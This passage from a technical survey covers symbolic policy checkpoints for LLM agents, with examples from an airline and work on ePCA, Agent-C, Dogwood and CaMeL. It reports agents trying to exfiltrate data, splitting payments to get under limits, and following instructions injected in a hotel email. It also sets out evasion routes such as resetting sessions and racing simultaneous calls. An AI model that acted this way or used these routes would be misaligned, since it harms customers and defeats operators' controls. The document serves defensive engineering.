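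A smaller experiment in *Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026) suggests that syntax errors are easy to fix. In each of five runs, a model drafted a rule from a single policy sentence and ended with one that passed all six hidden test cases, though in two runs it first had to fix the same syntax error. Starting from the same faulty drafts, the model's first repair worked in 5 of 10 runs when the error message only named the missing symbol, and in all 10 when it explained the fix. Models were less reliable at reviewing long policies. When a rule that could never apply was planted in a policy of 64 rules, they noticed it in only two or three of ten cases, whereas an ordinary program found it every time.

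### Exceptions to exceptions

Real policies are full of exceptions, and exceptions have exceptions of their own. Suppose the airline expands its rule as follows. A customer can't cancel after flying any part of the trip, unless the airline has cancelled a later leg. That exception lapses if the customer has accepted a replacement flight. A customer with a medical certificate on file may always cancel. The correct condition is:

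```
may_cancel = no_leg_flown
          OR (airline_cancelled_leg AND NOT accepted_replacement)
          OR medical_certificate
```

A translator could easily misplace a bracket:

```
may_cancel = no_leg_flown
          OR ((airline_cancelled_leg OR medical_certificate)
              AND NOT accepted_replacement)
```

The two versions agree on 14 of the 16 true-or-false combinations of the four facts. They differ only for a customer who has flown a leg, accepted a replacement and then fallen ill. The second version wrongly refuses that customer, even though it is valid code and every name in it comes from the policy.

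In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) tested models on rules with this structure. Their company, Aethis, sells a rule engine, so they have an interest in the result. Under an invented law on spacecraft crews, every pilot needs 500 flight hours and a licence. Pilots aged 60 or over are exempt, except on orbital missions, and anyone with 1,000 hours is always exempt. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 got 7 of 68 cases wrong, the same seven in all ten repeated runs. One error was rejecting a 59-year-old with 1,000 hours, apparently because it treated the 1,000-hour exemption as dependent on age.

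By April, the error rate had fallen from 10% to 1.5% under the same model name, without an announced update. The models in this test applied the rules to cases rather than translating them, so the figures don't directly measure translation errors. But they show that a model can misread nested exceptions consistently, and a majority vote over several drafts wouldn't correct a consistent error. The unannounced improvement is also a reason to freeze a translation, since a later change to the model could just as easily increase errors.

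### The guarantee covers the rule as written

A checkpoint with the misplaced bracket would run without errors and still refuse the sick customer every time. Simpson and colleagues separate finding the right source text, translating it into rules, and executing the rules, and they claim a guarantee only for the execution. Palumbo and colleagues make the same limited claim for their Datalog monitor, which can't recover a condition that the policy's author left out.

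Habib and colleagues loaded their translated policies into NIST's reference engine and sent it 390 access requests. All 390 decisions matched the loaded policy, but 98 of 715 permissions gave more access than the original text. The engine can't evaluate conditions such as "before registration closes", so the export had dropped them. At the airline, "customers may cancel within 24 hours of booking" would become "customers may cancel". Habib and colleagues recommend a stricter export that leaves permissions with such conditions out of the engine and lists them for another program to check. The engine then refuses requests that depend on those permissions.

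A formal proof can have the same limitation. In *VeriGuard* (2025), a model turns a plain-language request into a policy program and formal constraints, and a verifier proves that the program satisfies the constraints. If the model misread the request, the program and the constraints may share the mistake, and the proof will still succeed. Someone who knows what the company meant has to compare the constraints with the request.

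### Defaults and conflicts

No policy mentions every possible call. The symbolic layer can refuse calls the policy doesn't mention (default-deny), following Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults, or allow them (default-allow). *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) sums up default-deny as "No grant, no effect". AgenticRei also applies default-deny to its own failures, so it refuses a call after a timeout or an internal error.

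The two defaults fail differently when somebody forgets a rule. Suppose the airline adds a tool for issuing vouchers, but nobody writes a rule for it. Under default-deny, the agent can't use the tool, and people will soon complain about the false blocks. Under default-allow, the agent can issue vouchers to anyone, and the airline might not notice for months. Default-deny is therefore the better choice for tools that move money or change records. However, it requires somebody to list every legitimate action, which is feasible for a narrow agent but hard for one with a command line. Palumbo and colleagues leave the default to whoever deploys their system.

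Default-deny gives less protection if a permission depends on the absence of a fact. The rule "Allow the cancellation if no leg is marked as flown" lets through a ticket whose record is missing. The permission should instead require positive evidence that the ticket has at least one leg and that every leg has the status "unflown".

Rules can also contradict each other. If the airline lets gold members cancel any ticket, and user 17 is a gold member, one rule permits cancelling ticket 410 and another forbids it. In many systems, the prohibition takes precedence. NIST's standard works this way, as does the Datalog monitor of Palumbo and colleagues. *Manage Access Policies*, from the data-infrastructure company Redpanda, describes the same choice and adds that an error in evaluating a prohibition also leads to a refusal. Nobody can then accidentally undo a prohibition by adding a permission.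 To let gold members cancel anyway, the airline has to write the exception into the prohibition itself.

Some systems use the order of the rules or a priority number instead, but then moving a rule can change what the agent may do. AgenticRei lets rule writers state that one rule outranks another. In an example from Joshi and colleagues, an organisation forbids the export of regulated datasets, but a higher-ranking permission applies to agents with a credential from the compliance office. Their claim that simpler engines can't express this policy seems too strong, because adding "unless the agent holds this credential" to the prohibition gives the same decision. An explicit priority is more useful when different departments own the two rules, because it records which department may overrule the other.

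### Duties that follow an action

Permissions and prohibitions determine whether a call may run. AgenticRei adds obligations, which are duties that arise because an action was permitted, and dispensations, which waive a duty in particular cases. For example, the airline might require a notice to its fraud team after every refund above 500 dollars, but waive it for refunds a supervisor has approved.

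AgenticRei attaches the duty to the tool's result for the agent to act on, sets a deadline, and alerts somebody if the deadline passes. The system is guaranteed to register the duty, but the model still has to carry it out. It would be safer for the refund tool to send something as simple as a notice automatically. NIST's engine can work this way. When Habib and colleagues registered four obligations with it and triggered each one, the engine carried out all four responses itself.

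### When company policy changes

If the airline later decides to let customers cancel an unflown return leg, somebody has to find every rule that came from the old sentence. NGAC-IR makes this a simple search by storing the source sentence with each rule. Simpson and colleagues have experts write test cases with known answers and keep them from one version to the next, so a revision that breaks an older rule fails a test before it reaches customers.

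Redpanda warns that a new policy may not take effect everywhere as soon as it is saved, because it takes time to reach the points where it is enforced. An airline that has just banned a type of refund should test that such a refund is blocked before relying on the ban. AgenticRei logs a fingerprint of the policy version behind each decision, in case the decision is disputed later.

In AgenticRei, a policy can change without anyone editing a rule, because a rule can refer to a whole class, such as "protected health information", and covers every type of record that somebody adds to the class. Joshi and colleagues argue that with an ordinary list, a new type stays unprotected until somebody notices. That is true only if a broader permission already covers the new type, because otherwise default-deny would block access. Classes save work, but *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) treats the same feature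 as a risk. Anyone who can edit the classes can change the policy, so the company has to guard the class list as carefully as the rules.

Limits can also loosen gradually. Joshi and colleagues describe financial firms that relax an agent's confirmation requirements step by step, until it has high-risk powers but only the oversight of a pilot project. If the limit is part of the policy, each increase is a recorded change that someone has to approve.

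Finally, the policy usually exists in both the checkpoint and the model's prompt. Hong and colleagues kept the full policy in the prompt in all their tests. They note that removing the enforced rules from the prompt would shorten it and might help the model follow the remaining rules, while keeping them lets the model choose a permitted action on the first attempt. If the airline keeps both copies, it has to update them together, or the agent will promise user 17 a cancellation that the checkpoint then refuses.

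## Checking an action against the current state and earlier actions

Once the policy is written as conditions that a program can read, the symbolic layer must check each proposed action against them. For most calls at the airline, this takes only a few lookups and comparisons. The check is harder when a fact is missing or when a rule depends on what the agent did earlier. Even a correct decision can be out of date by the time the action runs.

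### One decision, step by step

Suppose the airline has four rules for cancellations:

- The ticket belongs to the logged-in user.
- The ticket has at least one leg, and every leg is unflown.
- The refund doesn't take the customer's refunds for the day above 500 dollars.
- The customer has clicked a confirmation box for this cancellation.

When the model proposes a cancellation, the symbolic layer works through four steps:

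1. It reads the facts that the rules mention from the trusted state: the user's ID, the ticket's owner, legs and price, and any recorded click.
2. It computes the state that the action would produce, without running the action. If ticket 204 were cancelled, user 17's refunds for the day would rise from 0 to 180 dollars.
3. It evaluates the rules, some on the present facts and others on the computed state.
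4. It refuses if the proposal breaks any of the first three rules, asks the user if only the confirmation is missing, and otherwise allows the call.

| | Ticket 204 | Ticket 305 | Ticket 410 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts read | owner 17, all legs unflown, 180 dollars, no refunds today | owner 22 | owner 17, first leg flown |
| State after the action | 204 cancelled, refunds today 180 dollars | 305 cancelled | 410 cancelled after partial use |
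| Rules | all hold except the confirmation | ownership rule fails | rule on unflown legs fails |
| Decision | ask user 17 | refuse | refuse |

Rules about limits require the second step. If user 17 has already received 360 dollars today, the current state is within the limit, and the problem appears only in the computed total of 540 dollars.

The question to the user comes last, because otherwise user 17 might confirm the cancellation of ticket 410 and then learn that the airline refuses it. The user's confirmation should count only for one exact call, here cancelling ticket 204 with a refund of 180 dollars, so that the model can't use it to cancel ticket 206. After the user confirms, the symbolic layer repeats all four steps, since a confirmation box can stay open for an hour.

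*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes a small language for rules of this kind. Each rule specifies a triggering event, the conditions to check and the response. In the paper's example, when the agent tries to transfer money and the recipient is not a family member, the system pauses and asks the user. A rule can also stop the agent, run a prepared action or have a language model examine its own plan. The last of these falls outside the symbolic layer because it returns the decision to a model. An action that triggers no rule goes ahead, which makes AgentSpec a default-allow system.

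In tests by Wang and colleagues, AgentSpec stopped more than 90% of unsafe code executions and all hazardous actions in simulated household tasks, adding only milliseconds of delay. Unsafe code is probably harder to catch because a condition such as "the command is destructive" has to cover many ways of writing commands that do the same thing. When OpenAI's model o1 wrote the rules for the household tasks, about 96% of the actions they flagged were dangerous, but they missed 29% of the dangerous actions.

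### When the check needs a solver

Ordinary code can make all three decisions in the table because it has every value. When some values are unknown, an SMT solver such as Z3 is useful. This program checks whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints can all be true at once and, if so, returns values that satisfy them.

For example, suppose user 17 has received 320 dollars today and the next refund is 165 euros, at an exchange rate the bank will set later. The airline knows only that a euro will cost between 1.05 and 1.10 dollars. The day's total would be 493.25 dollars at the lowest rate and 501.50 at the highest. A programmer can test both ends of one range by hand, but a solver can do the same for dozens of unknowns that depend on one another. The plan that ends in cancel_ticket(x) also contains an unknown, since the agent has yet to look up ticket x.

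Wu and colleagues use Z3 for every decision in ePCA (executable Proof-Constrained Action), the framework behind their proof that a checkpoint keeps a system in permitted states. A fixed translation turns the proposed action *j* into a formula, written ⟦*j*⟧. The solver then receives the current state *s*, the action and the safety rules Φ as one formula:

*C* = *s* ∧ ⟦*j*⟧ ∧ Φ

The sign ∧ means "and". ePCA runs the action if the formula is satisfiable, meaning that some assignment of values makes it true, and blocks the action if the formula is unsatisfiable.

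In one recorded run, the daily limit was 500 and the agent first transferred 350. When it proposed another 250, the solver found the formula unsatisfiable and returned the conflicting statements, including the starting total, the limit, the two transfers and the quota rule. Simple addition would have led to the same decision, but the solver's list of conflicting statements lets a program give a specific reason for the refusal.

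### Consistent with the rules, or certain to obey them

A satisfiable formula shows only that the state, the action and the rules are consistent with one another. If a fact is missing, the formula can be satisfiable even though the action would break a rule.

Suppose the airline pays refunds only to accounts that it has verified. The model proposes a refund of 180 dollars to a new account, and the solver receives:

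```
State:   refunds_today = 0
Action:  new_total = refunds_today + 180
Rules:   new_total <= 500  AND  recipient_verified = true
```

If the program doesn't load `recipient_verified` from the database, perhaps because a programmer added the rule later and forgot the lookup, the solver treats the field as an unknown and searches for a value that makes the formula true. It sets the field to true and reports that the formula is satisfiable. The system then sends the refund, although the solver has shown only that the rules would allow it if the account were verified.

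The stronger test looks for a violation. It asks whether the state and the action can hold together with the *negation* of the rules:

*s* ∧ ⟦*j*⟧ ∧ ¬Φ

Here ¬ means "not", so the solver looks for a case in which the total exceeds 500 or the account is unverified. It finds one by setting `recipient_verified` to false, so the checkpoint either refuses the refund or looks up the missing field and tries again. The checkpoint allows the action only if this formula is unsatisfiable, in which case the state and the action together guarantee that the rules hold, a relation called entailment.

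| `recipient_verified` in the state | Can the rules hold? | Can the rules fail? | First test | Stronger test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | yes | no | allow | allow |
| false | no | yes | refuse | refuse |
| missing | yes | yes | allow | refuse |

The two tests agree when the state and the action are consistent with each other and together determine the value of every variable in the rules, because exactly one of the two formulas is then satisfiable. They disagree when the exchange rate is unknown. The first test would allow the refund of 165 euros because some rates keep the total under 500, but the stronger test would refuse it because other rates don't.

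The stronger test fails if the data contradict themselves, for instance because one table lists ticket 204 as flown and another lists it as unflown. No assignment satisfies such a state, so the formula with the negated rules is also unsatisfiable, and the checkpoint would allow any action. The checkpoint should therefore first confirm that the state and the action are consistent. It should also refuse the action if the solver times out.

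Facts about the result of an action can also be missing. If the formula for a transfer doesn't require the daily limit to stay at 500, the solver can raise the limit to 1,000 under the first test and approve a transfer of 600. ePCA seems to guard against this. Some of the conflicting statements in the recorded run have names suggesting that they hold the limit constant from one step to the next.

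### What the theorem about ePCA requires

The theorem in Wu and colleagues' paper is the guarantee introduced earlier: if the initial state *s*₀ satisfies Φ, so does every state that the agent can reach through the checkpoint. The proof is by induction, and its step has to cover both of the solver's answers:

- **Start.** People have checked *s*₀ against the rules, so it satisfies Φ.
- **Step, action blocked.** Suppose the state *s*ₖ satisfies Φ and the solver finds the formula for the next action unsatisfiable. The action doesn't run, the state stays as it was, and it still satisfies Φ.
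- **Step, action allowed.** Suppose instead that the formula is satisfiable. The action runs and produces *s*ₖ₊₁, which satisfies Φ provided that the formula describes the result faithfully.

The proof assumes that the model can't alter the rules or the recorded state, that no action bypasses the checkpoint, and that the formula captures everything the action does, including side effects. An engineer can ensure the first two with ordinary isolation, but the third is much harder. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that translating open-ended requests into logic is still a research problem, and they restrict the agent to a small set of typed actions so people can inspect every translation by hand.

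Even if the translation is correct, the last step of the proof has a gap. A satisfiable formula shows only that *some* next state permitted by the formula obeys the rules. The real next state is guaranteed to be that one only if the formula permits a single next state. The proof requires that an action that would break a rule always produces a contradiction. Wu and colleagues state this property as a design objective, but the lemma in their appendix instead proves that an action which runs successfully has a satisfiable formula, and a harmful action could have one too.

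The stronger test relies on a weaker assumption, that the formula permits the real next state. The formula may still leave some facts open. If no state the formula permits breaks the rules, then the real next state obeys them.

### How ePCA performed

Wu and colleagues tested ePCA on 90 short tasks about payments under a daily limit of 500. In 30 tasks, the instructions encouraged the agent to split a forbidden payment into smaller ones. In another 30, the instructions offered tools for raising the limit or the agent's privileges. The last 30 were harmless payments. Five of the six models produced valid results, and with all five, ePCA blocked every attack and none of the harmless payments.

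The team compared ePCA with conventional access rules that consider each call alone, and with a model-based judge. The conventional rules blocked only half the attacks with four of the five models, mainly because they let through forbidden payments that the agent had split into permitted steps. The judge blocked between 43% and 100% of the attacks, depending on the model. ePCA's solver took 0.44 milliseconds per check on average, and 99% of checks finished within 2.29 milliseconds. The judge took about 15 seconds. Its time includes generating a full answer, while ePCA's covers only the solver, but the gap is so large that this hardly matters.

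In a second scenario, an agent running the model Kimi K2.5 tried for 12 rounds to move confidential data out of a company network. The checkpoint let it read the data from inside the network, then marked the session as carrying secrets, a simple form of data labeling. From then on, the checkpoint refused every switch to the public internet, and the agent eventually gave up.

Wu and colleagues call these scenarios illustrative and make no claim about general performance. The perfect score is unsurprising, because the attacks targeted exactly the rules the team had encoded, and the state contained every value those rules use. The payment rules use only the running total, the limit and the agent's privilege level, so satisfiability and entailment give the same answer there. The test does show that the mechanism works and is fast, and that a check with a running total stops attacks that a check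 with no memory misses.

### Running totals

Enforcing the airline's limit of 500 dollars in refunds a day requires the same kind of memory. User 17 asks to cancel tickets 204, 206 and 208, each for a refund of 180 dollars. Each refund is under the limit on its own, so the symbolic layer has to keep a running total. The first refund brings the day's total to 180 dollars and the second to 360. The symbolic layer refuses the third because it would bring the total to 540.

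The layer stores the total in the trusted state and updates it after each refund, so it doesn't have to reread the whole history. It can then check a rule about past actions against the current state, using the same four-step decision. In ePCA's payment test, the state likewise consists of the amount paid out so far, the limit and the privilege level.

Policy languages have begun to support such rules directly. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) reports on Dogwood, which Amazon Web Services (AWS) released in the summer of 2026. Cedar, the company's older policy language, evaluates each request in isolation. Dogwood adds conditions on earlier tool calls, such as whether one happened within the last hour, how many there were, or their total amount. The software checks each condition against the recorded events and passes the result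 to Cedar as one more fact.

Even a limit on a simple total can fail if the agent makes several calls at once. In an AWS example that InfoQ describes, an agent sends three transfers of 2,000 dollars at the same moment, under a limit of 5,000. If the rule adds up completed transfers, the system allows all three because none has completed when it checks them. If the rule adds up requested transfers, the third brings the total to 6,000 and the system refuses it. At the airline, three simultaneous refunds would get past the 500-dollar limit in the same way.

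However, counting requests can make the total too high. According to AWS's *Authoring temporal policies*, the system records a request as soon as it authorises it, so a refund that the bank then rejects still counts. User 17 may therefore be refused a legitimate refund later. The airline can avoid this by subtracting the amount from the total when a refund fails.

The rule must also specify whose total it limits. Dogwood's history covers one session, and the caller supplies the session's ID. AWS warns that a determined caller can reset the count by starting a new session, so such a limit only restrains callers who cooperate. AWS's *Temporal policies* explains that adding or changing a rule about history also invalidates the sessions in progress, and each new session begins with an empty record. The airline should therefore keep the day's refunds in its own database under user 17, so that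 they survive new conversations and policy updates.

"A day" is also ambiguous, since it can mean the last 24 hours or the calendar day. Dogwood's time windows cover a set period before the current request, up to 24 hours in the AWS service, and InfoQ lists windows tied to the clock among the planned features. If an airline limits refunds to 500 dollars a day, a customer who got 400 dollars back at 11 pm can't get another 180 at 1 am under a 24-hour rolling window, but can if the limit restarts at midnight. The rule must also handle a total exactly at the limit correctly. AWS's sample rule refuses a transfer that would bring the total to 3,000 dollars or more, whereas an airline that permits refunds of up to 500 dollars must refuse only totals above 500.

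### Rules about order

Other rules depend on the sequence of calls. "No other tool before authentication succeeds" is a typical one. In temporal logic, a form of logic with operators for time, it looks like this:

□ (other_tool → ◆ login_succeeded)

The box □ means "at every step" and the diamond ◆ means "at some earlier step". Before the agent calls any tool other than the login tool, a login must have succeeded.

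A monitor, the part of the symbolic layer that keeps track of such rules, can enforce this one with a single stored value, `logged_in`, which starts as false:

1. The model proposes looking up a ticket. The value is false, so the monitor refuses.
2. The model calls the login tool and the login fails. The value stays false, because the rule requires a success.
3. The customer corrects the password and the tool reports success. The monitor sets the value to true.
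4. The model proposes the lookup again, and the monitor allows it.

The monitor must determine whether the login succeeded from the tool's result, not from the model's output. The airline would probably also want the value reset to false when the customer logs out, which changes the rule to "there has been a successful login, and no logout since".

Software can build such monitors automatically. *LogicGuard* (Gokhale, Srivastava and Bullo, 2025) expresses its rules in linear temporal logic and uses existing software to convert them into automata, which are machines with a fixed set of states that move from one state to another as events arrive. The automata check each action before an agent in a simulated household or in Minecraft performs it. The monitor only has to store the automaton's current state, however long the session lasts.

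LogicGuard also uses a language model to analyze completed runs and write new rules, such as one against crafting a second wooden pickaxe. On 100 household tasks, this raised the completion rate by 25% over the same kind of planner without it. But the system drops a rule that the agent triggers too often, in case the rule is too strict. That is reasonable for rules that save effort, but not for an airline's refund limit, because a model that repeatedly tried to exceed the limit would eventually cause the system to drop it.

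A rule about the order of calls often has to compare details of two calls, and a single stored true-or-false value doesn't hold those details. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a system that records each call with its arguments, its result and relevant facts read just before the call. When the model proposes the next call, Agent-C adds it to this record, translates the record and the rules into a formula, and uses an SMT solver to check whether the formula is satisfiable. Because the record contains actual values, the solver should have little left to fill in.

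One of its rules lets a shop's customer-service agent open an order only after the agent has successfully searched for a user by email and only if that user owns the order. In one test without this rule, an agent with a model-based judge opened the order of a customer it had not yet identified and disclosed the details. The rule prevents that, but a stranger who knows the customer's email address would still pass the check, so a real shop should identify customers by their login session instead.

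A second Agent-C rule looks precise but omits part of the policy it encodes. The shop allows refunds to the original payment method or to an existing gift card in the customer's account. Kamath and colleagues translate this as "the payment method is the same, or its name contains `gift_card`" and call the translation faithful. But the rule doesn't check who owns the gift card, so a refund to someone else's card would pass unless the refund tool checks ownership itself.

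On retail and airline tasks from τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-Bench, Agent-C brought compliance with the encoded policies to 100% for every model:

| | Compliance without Agent-C | Compliance with Agent-C | Tasks completed without | Tasks completed with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.4% | 100% | 71.8% | 75.2% |
| GPT-5 | 83.7% | 100% | 66.1% | 70.6% |

The perfect compliance follows largely from the design, since a call that breaks an encoded rule can't run. The rise in completed tasks is more interesting, but a task counts as completed only if the agent also obeyed the policy. Some of the gain may therefore come from tasks in which the agent had previously reached the goal by breaking the policy.

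Agent-C can read the internal probabilities of open-weight models, so it can interrupt a model while it is generating a tool call and make it regenerate only the faulty part. With commercial models, Agent-C has to prompt the model again from the beginning. The open model Qwen3-32B completed 53% of the retail tasks with Agent-C, 37% with AgentSpec and 26% with no guardrail. Kamath and colleagues point out that AgentSpec's rules can't refer to the state behind the tools, such as who owns an order.

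Dogwood can also connect two calls. In one AWS example, the agent may transfer money only to an account that an earlier lookup returned, which stops it from inventing an account number. The airline could likewise accept only ticket numbers that the booking system has listed during the conversation. In another example, an approval is good for one transfer:

```
permit the transfer if
    no transfer has completed
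    since the last approval
```

This rule has to check completed transfers, because a rule about requests would count the current request and block it. But that brings back the problem with simultaneous calls. If the agent sends two transfers right after one approval, both can pass, because neither has completed when the system checks the other. A safer design marks the approval as used when the system authorises the first transfer.

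Rules that require a later action are harder to enforce. A rule such as "After opening a file, close it" gives no grounds for refusing any particular call, because the agent can always close the file later. Agent-C checks these rules when the agent tries to finish, and ends the session with an error if a required call is still missing. It can't force the model to make the call. Dogwood doesn't yet support such rules.

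A checkpoint is harder to run when it has to consider earlier actions. InfoQ reports that a Dogwood check can take longer as the record of events grows, and that the tools for analysing Cedar policies mathematically don't work on rules about history. AWS supports Dogwood in its own agent service but intends the published interpreter only for experiments. Anyone who runs the language independently needs reliable timestamps and an event log that the agent can't forge, because the checks depend on the log being accurate.

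### Checking a whole plan in advance

Checking each call as it arrives can leave a task half done. Suppose user 17 wants to cancel tickets 204, 206 and 208, but only if all three can be refunded today. A step-by-step check allows the first two cancellations and refuses the third, so the user loses two tickets and still holds the other.

If the model states the whole plan first, the symbolic layer can simulate it. Each action needs a precondition, which must hold before the action, and an effect, which describes what the action changes. For a cancellation, the preconditions are the airline's rules, and the effects are that the ticket becomes cancelled and the day's refunds rise by its price. The program starts from a copy of the real state and applies the effects one after another:

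| Step | Simulated refunds before | Simulated refunds after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| cancel_ticket(204) | 0 | 180 | passes |
| cancel_ticket(206) | 180 | 360 | passes |
| cancel_ticket(208) | 360 | 540 | breaks the limit |

The program rejects the plan at the third step, before any step has run. The model can tell user 17 about the limit and suggest cancelling the third ticket tomorrow.

In *SAGE*, Bui, Moon and colleagues (2026) built a checker of this kind for household robots. It uses preconditions and effects, an old technique from AI planning, and needs only about 250 lines of code. To pick up an object, for example, the robot must have found it and have an empty hand. If a plan has the robot take a potato from a closed fridge, the checker stops at that step and returns a reason from a fixed list. The model then rewrites only the failed part of the plan.

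Bui and colleagues tested the checker in a household simulator, where it took 0.008 milliseconds per plan. Across four models and 38 tasks, it blocked 206 actions whose preconditions were not met. For the simplest planner, which writes its plan in one go, the share of steps that the simulator accepted rose by 11 percentage points. The simulator does not use the checker's rules to accept or reject steps. For planners that were already more structured, the gains were smaller and could have been due to chance.

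A valid plan can still fail to achieve its goal. On a separate household benchmark, the checker removed redundant steps, but the plans achieved their goals no more often than before. SAGE has also never run on a physical robot, where an action may not have its expected effect. For example, if the robot drops the potato, the actual state no longer matches the simulated one.

The airline has the same problem when the plan depends on information that the agent has not yet looked up, or when a tool fails halfway. Simulation is best for finding plans that will fail early, before they run, but the checkpoint still has to check every call against the real state when the plan reaches that call.

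### When the state changes after the check

Even a check against the real state can be out of date by the time the action runs. Suppose the symbolic layer reads at 2:00:00 pm that nobody has flown on ticket 204. One second later, gate staff scan user 17's boarding pass, and one second after that the cancellation runs. The airline has now refunded a passenger who is walking onto the plane, even though the rules were correct and the facts were accurate when the layer read them.

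The formal guarantees assume this case doesn't occur. In Agent-C's mathematical model, only the agent's own tool calls change the state behind the tools, and ePCA's theorem assumes that no change bypasses the checkpoint. At an airline, however, gate staff, the website and other agents write to the same database. Reading the facts just before the call, as Agent-C does, shortens the time in which they can change but doesn't eliminate it.

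The remedy is to do the check and the action in one database transaction, a group of operations that the database carries out completely or not at all:

1. The program starts a transaction and locks the records for ticket 204 and its legs, along with user 17's refund total for the day. Other programs can't change them until it has finished.
2. It reads the facts from the locked records and evaluates the rules.
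3. If a rule fails, it ends the transaction without changing anything.
4. If all the rules pass, it marks the ticket as cancelled, adds 180 dollars to the total, saves both changes together and releases the locks.

If the gate scan comes first, the check finds a flown leg and rejects the cancellation. If the cancellation comes first, the scanner waits briefly and then rejects the boarding pass. The same locks handle simultaneous refunds. The second refund waits for the first and reads a total of 180 dollars, and the third reads 360 dollars and fails.

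The locks are needed because many databases let two transactions read the same value at the same time. Without locks, two refunds could each read a total of 180 dollars, compute a new total of 360 and pass, although together they bring the total to 540. A database can also prevent this with its strictest setting, usually called "serializable", which guarantees the same result as running the transactions one after another. For a simple rule, a single conditional command is enough, such as "cancel ticket 204 if user 17 owns it and all its legs are unflown". If the database reports that it changed no record, the condition no longer held.

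The program shouldn't hold the locks while it waits for a person. If user 17 took ten minutes to click "confirm", gate staff couldn't update the ticket until then. The symbolic layer should check once before it shows the box and again, inside the transaction, after the click. If the refund has changed between the two checks, the layer needs to ask for confirmation again, because user 17 agreed to a different amount.

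A transaction also can't include a system that the airline doesn't control, such as the bank that pays the refund. The airline can instead reserve the money before it contacts the bank. In one transaction, it checks the rules, marks the ticket as "being cancelled" and adds 180 dollars to the day's total as a pending refund. It then sends the bank a payment order with a unique reference number, so that the bank doesn't pay twice if the order is repeated. If the bank accepts the order, the airline completes the cancellation. If the bank rejects it, the airline restores the ticket and subtracts the pending amount. If no answer arrives, the amount stays reserved until someone confirms whether the bank paid.

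A separate gateway in front of the tools can block most bad calls, but it usually can't take part in the booking system's transactions. If a rule depends on facts that can change at any moment, the cancellation tool should repeat the check in the same transaction that cancels the booking.

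## Following data and the real effects of commands

To decide whether to allow cancel_ticket(204), the checkpoint needs only the ticket number, the trusted state and its record of earlier calls, but some other calls require more information. Suppose the airline's agent can also send email and proposes a message to an outside address. The message is harmless if it summarises user 17's itinerary at the user's request. The airline should block it if it contains user 22's travel dates, or if the agent wrote it only because a document contained an instruction to do so. The function is the same in each case, and a program can't reliably tell from the text whose data it contains or why the model wrote it. Palumbo and colleagues conclude that a checkpoint needs a record of which earlier messages and results influenced an action.

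The text of a shell command often doesn't show what the command will do. Watching the command run would show its effects, but by then the data may be gone.

### Labels and the join

Information-flow control attaches a label to each piece of data and carries the label along as the data moves. Dorothy Denning published the mathematics for ordinary programs in 1976, and Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, apply it to agents. They use two kinds of label:

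- A confidentiality label records who may see the data. In the simplest version, data is either public (L, for low) or secret (H, for high).
- An integrity label records whether an attacker could have influenced the data, which is either trusted (T) or untrusted (U).

The sign ⊑ orders labels by how much they restrict the data, so L ⊑ H and T ⊑ U. Data may move to a place with a more restrictive label, but not a less restrictive one. The join of two labels, written ⊔, is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both, so L ⊔ H = H and T ⊔ U = U. If a program combines a trusted, secret booking with an untrusted, public web page, it joins the secrecy and trust labels separately, and the result is secret and untrusted.

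A confidentiality label can also list the permitted readers. User 17 and the airline's staff may read user 17's booking, and user 22 and the staff may read user 22's. Only the staff may read a document that draws on both, so the join of two lists of readers is their intersection:

{user 17, staff} ⊔ {user 22, staff} = {staff}

When a program copies data, the copy keeps its label, and when a program combines data, the result gets the join of their labels. Language models are harder to handle because nobody can trace exactly which part of the input led to which part of the output. Costa and colleagues therefore give the output the join of the labels of everything the model was given, so a conversation's label can become more restrictive but not less. Once the agent has read one untrusted email, everything it writes counts as untrusted, even text that has nothing to do with the email.

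### How labels limit prompt injection

Suppose user 17 asks the agent to read a hotel's confirmation and email a summary of the trip to their sister. An attacker has hidden an instruction in the confirmation to send the user's bookings to the attacker's address.

1. The agent looks up user 17's bookings. They are trusted, and only user 17 and the staff may read them.
2. The agent reads the confirmation, which is untrusted. The whole conversation is now untrusted, and its permitted readers are still user 17 and the staff.
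3. The model follows the hidden instruction and proposes an email to the attacker. The proposal inherits the conversation's labels.
4. The checkpoint compares those labels with its rules and refuses.

Costa and colleagues describe two rules, either of which would stop this attack. A trusted-action rule permits a consequential call only if the model decided on it in a trusted context. A permitted-flow rule lets data go only to people listed as its readers. Neither rule depends on recognising the hidden text as an attack, so rewording the text doesn't help the attacker.

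*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) combines the permitted-flow and trusted-action rules. A consequential action must satisfy the trusted-action rule. The permitted-flow rule alone would let an injected instruction cancel user 17's ticket, because a cancellation sends no data to anyone. A call that sends data out may satisfy either rule, so user 17 can deliberately share a booking with someone outside the list under the trusted-action rule.

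Even then, the checkpoint would also refuse the email to the sister, because the agent has read an untrusted document and the sister isn't on the list of readers. Most later work on labels has tried to avoid such refusals without making the attack possible again.

### CaMeL: planning before reading

In 2023 Simon Willison proposed dividing an agent's work between two models. A planner has access to the tools but never reads untrusted text, which is handled by a quarantined model without tools. That model's answers are stored in variables, which the planner can pass to a tool by name without seeing what they contain.

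CaMeL, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, adds labels to this arrangement. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. The planner reads the user's request and writes the whole plan as a program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
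3. Where the plan needs a fact from untrusted text, the interpreter gives the text to the quarantined model and stores the answer in a variable.
4. The interpreter attaches "capabilities" to every value, which record where it came from and who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy written as a Python function examines the tool, the arguments and their capabilities, and allows or refuses the call.

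*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a formal model of agents, expresses these capabilities as labels and joins the labels when data is combined.

In an example from Nikolaou and colleagues, the plan is to read the messages in a chat channel, have the quarantined model find Bob's email address in them, and send Bob a note about a meeting. An attacker who posts in the channel can't add a step, because the planner finished the plan before the system read the messages. But the attacker can trick the quarantined model into returning a different address. CaMeL guards against this by recording the sources of data, so a policy can block emails to any address that came from an untrusted channel.

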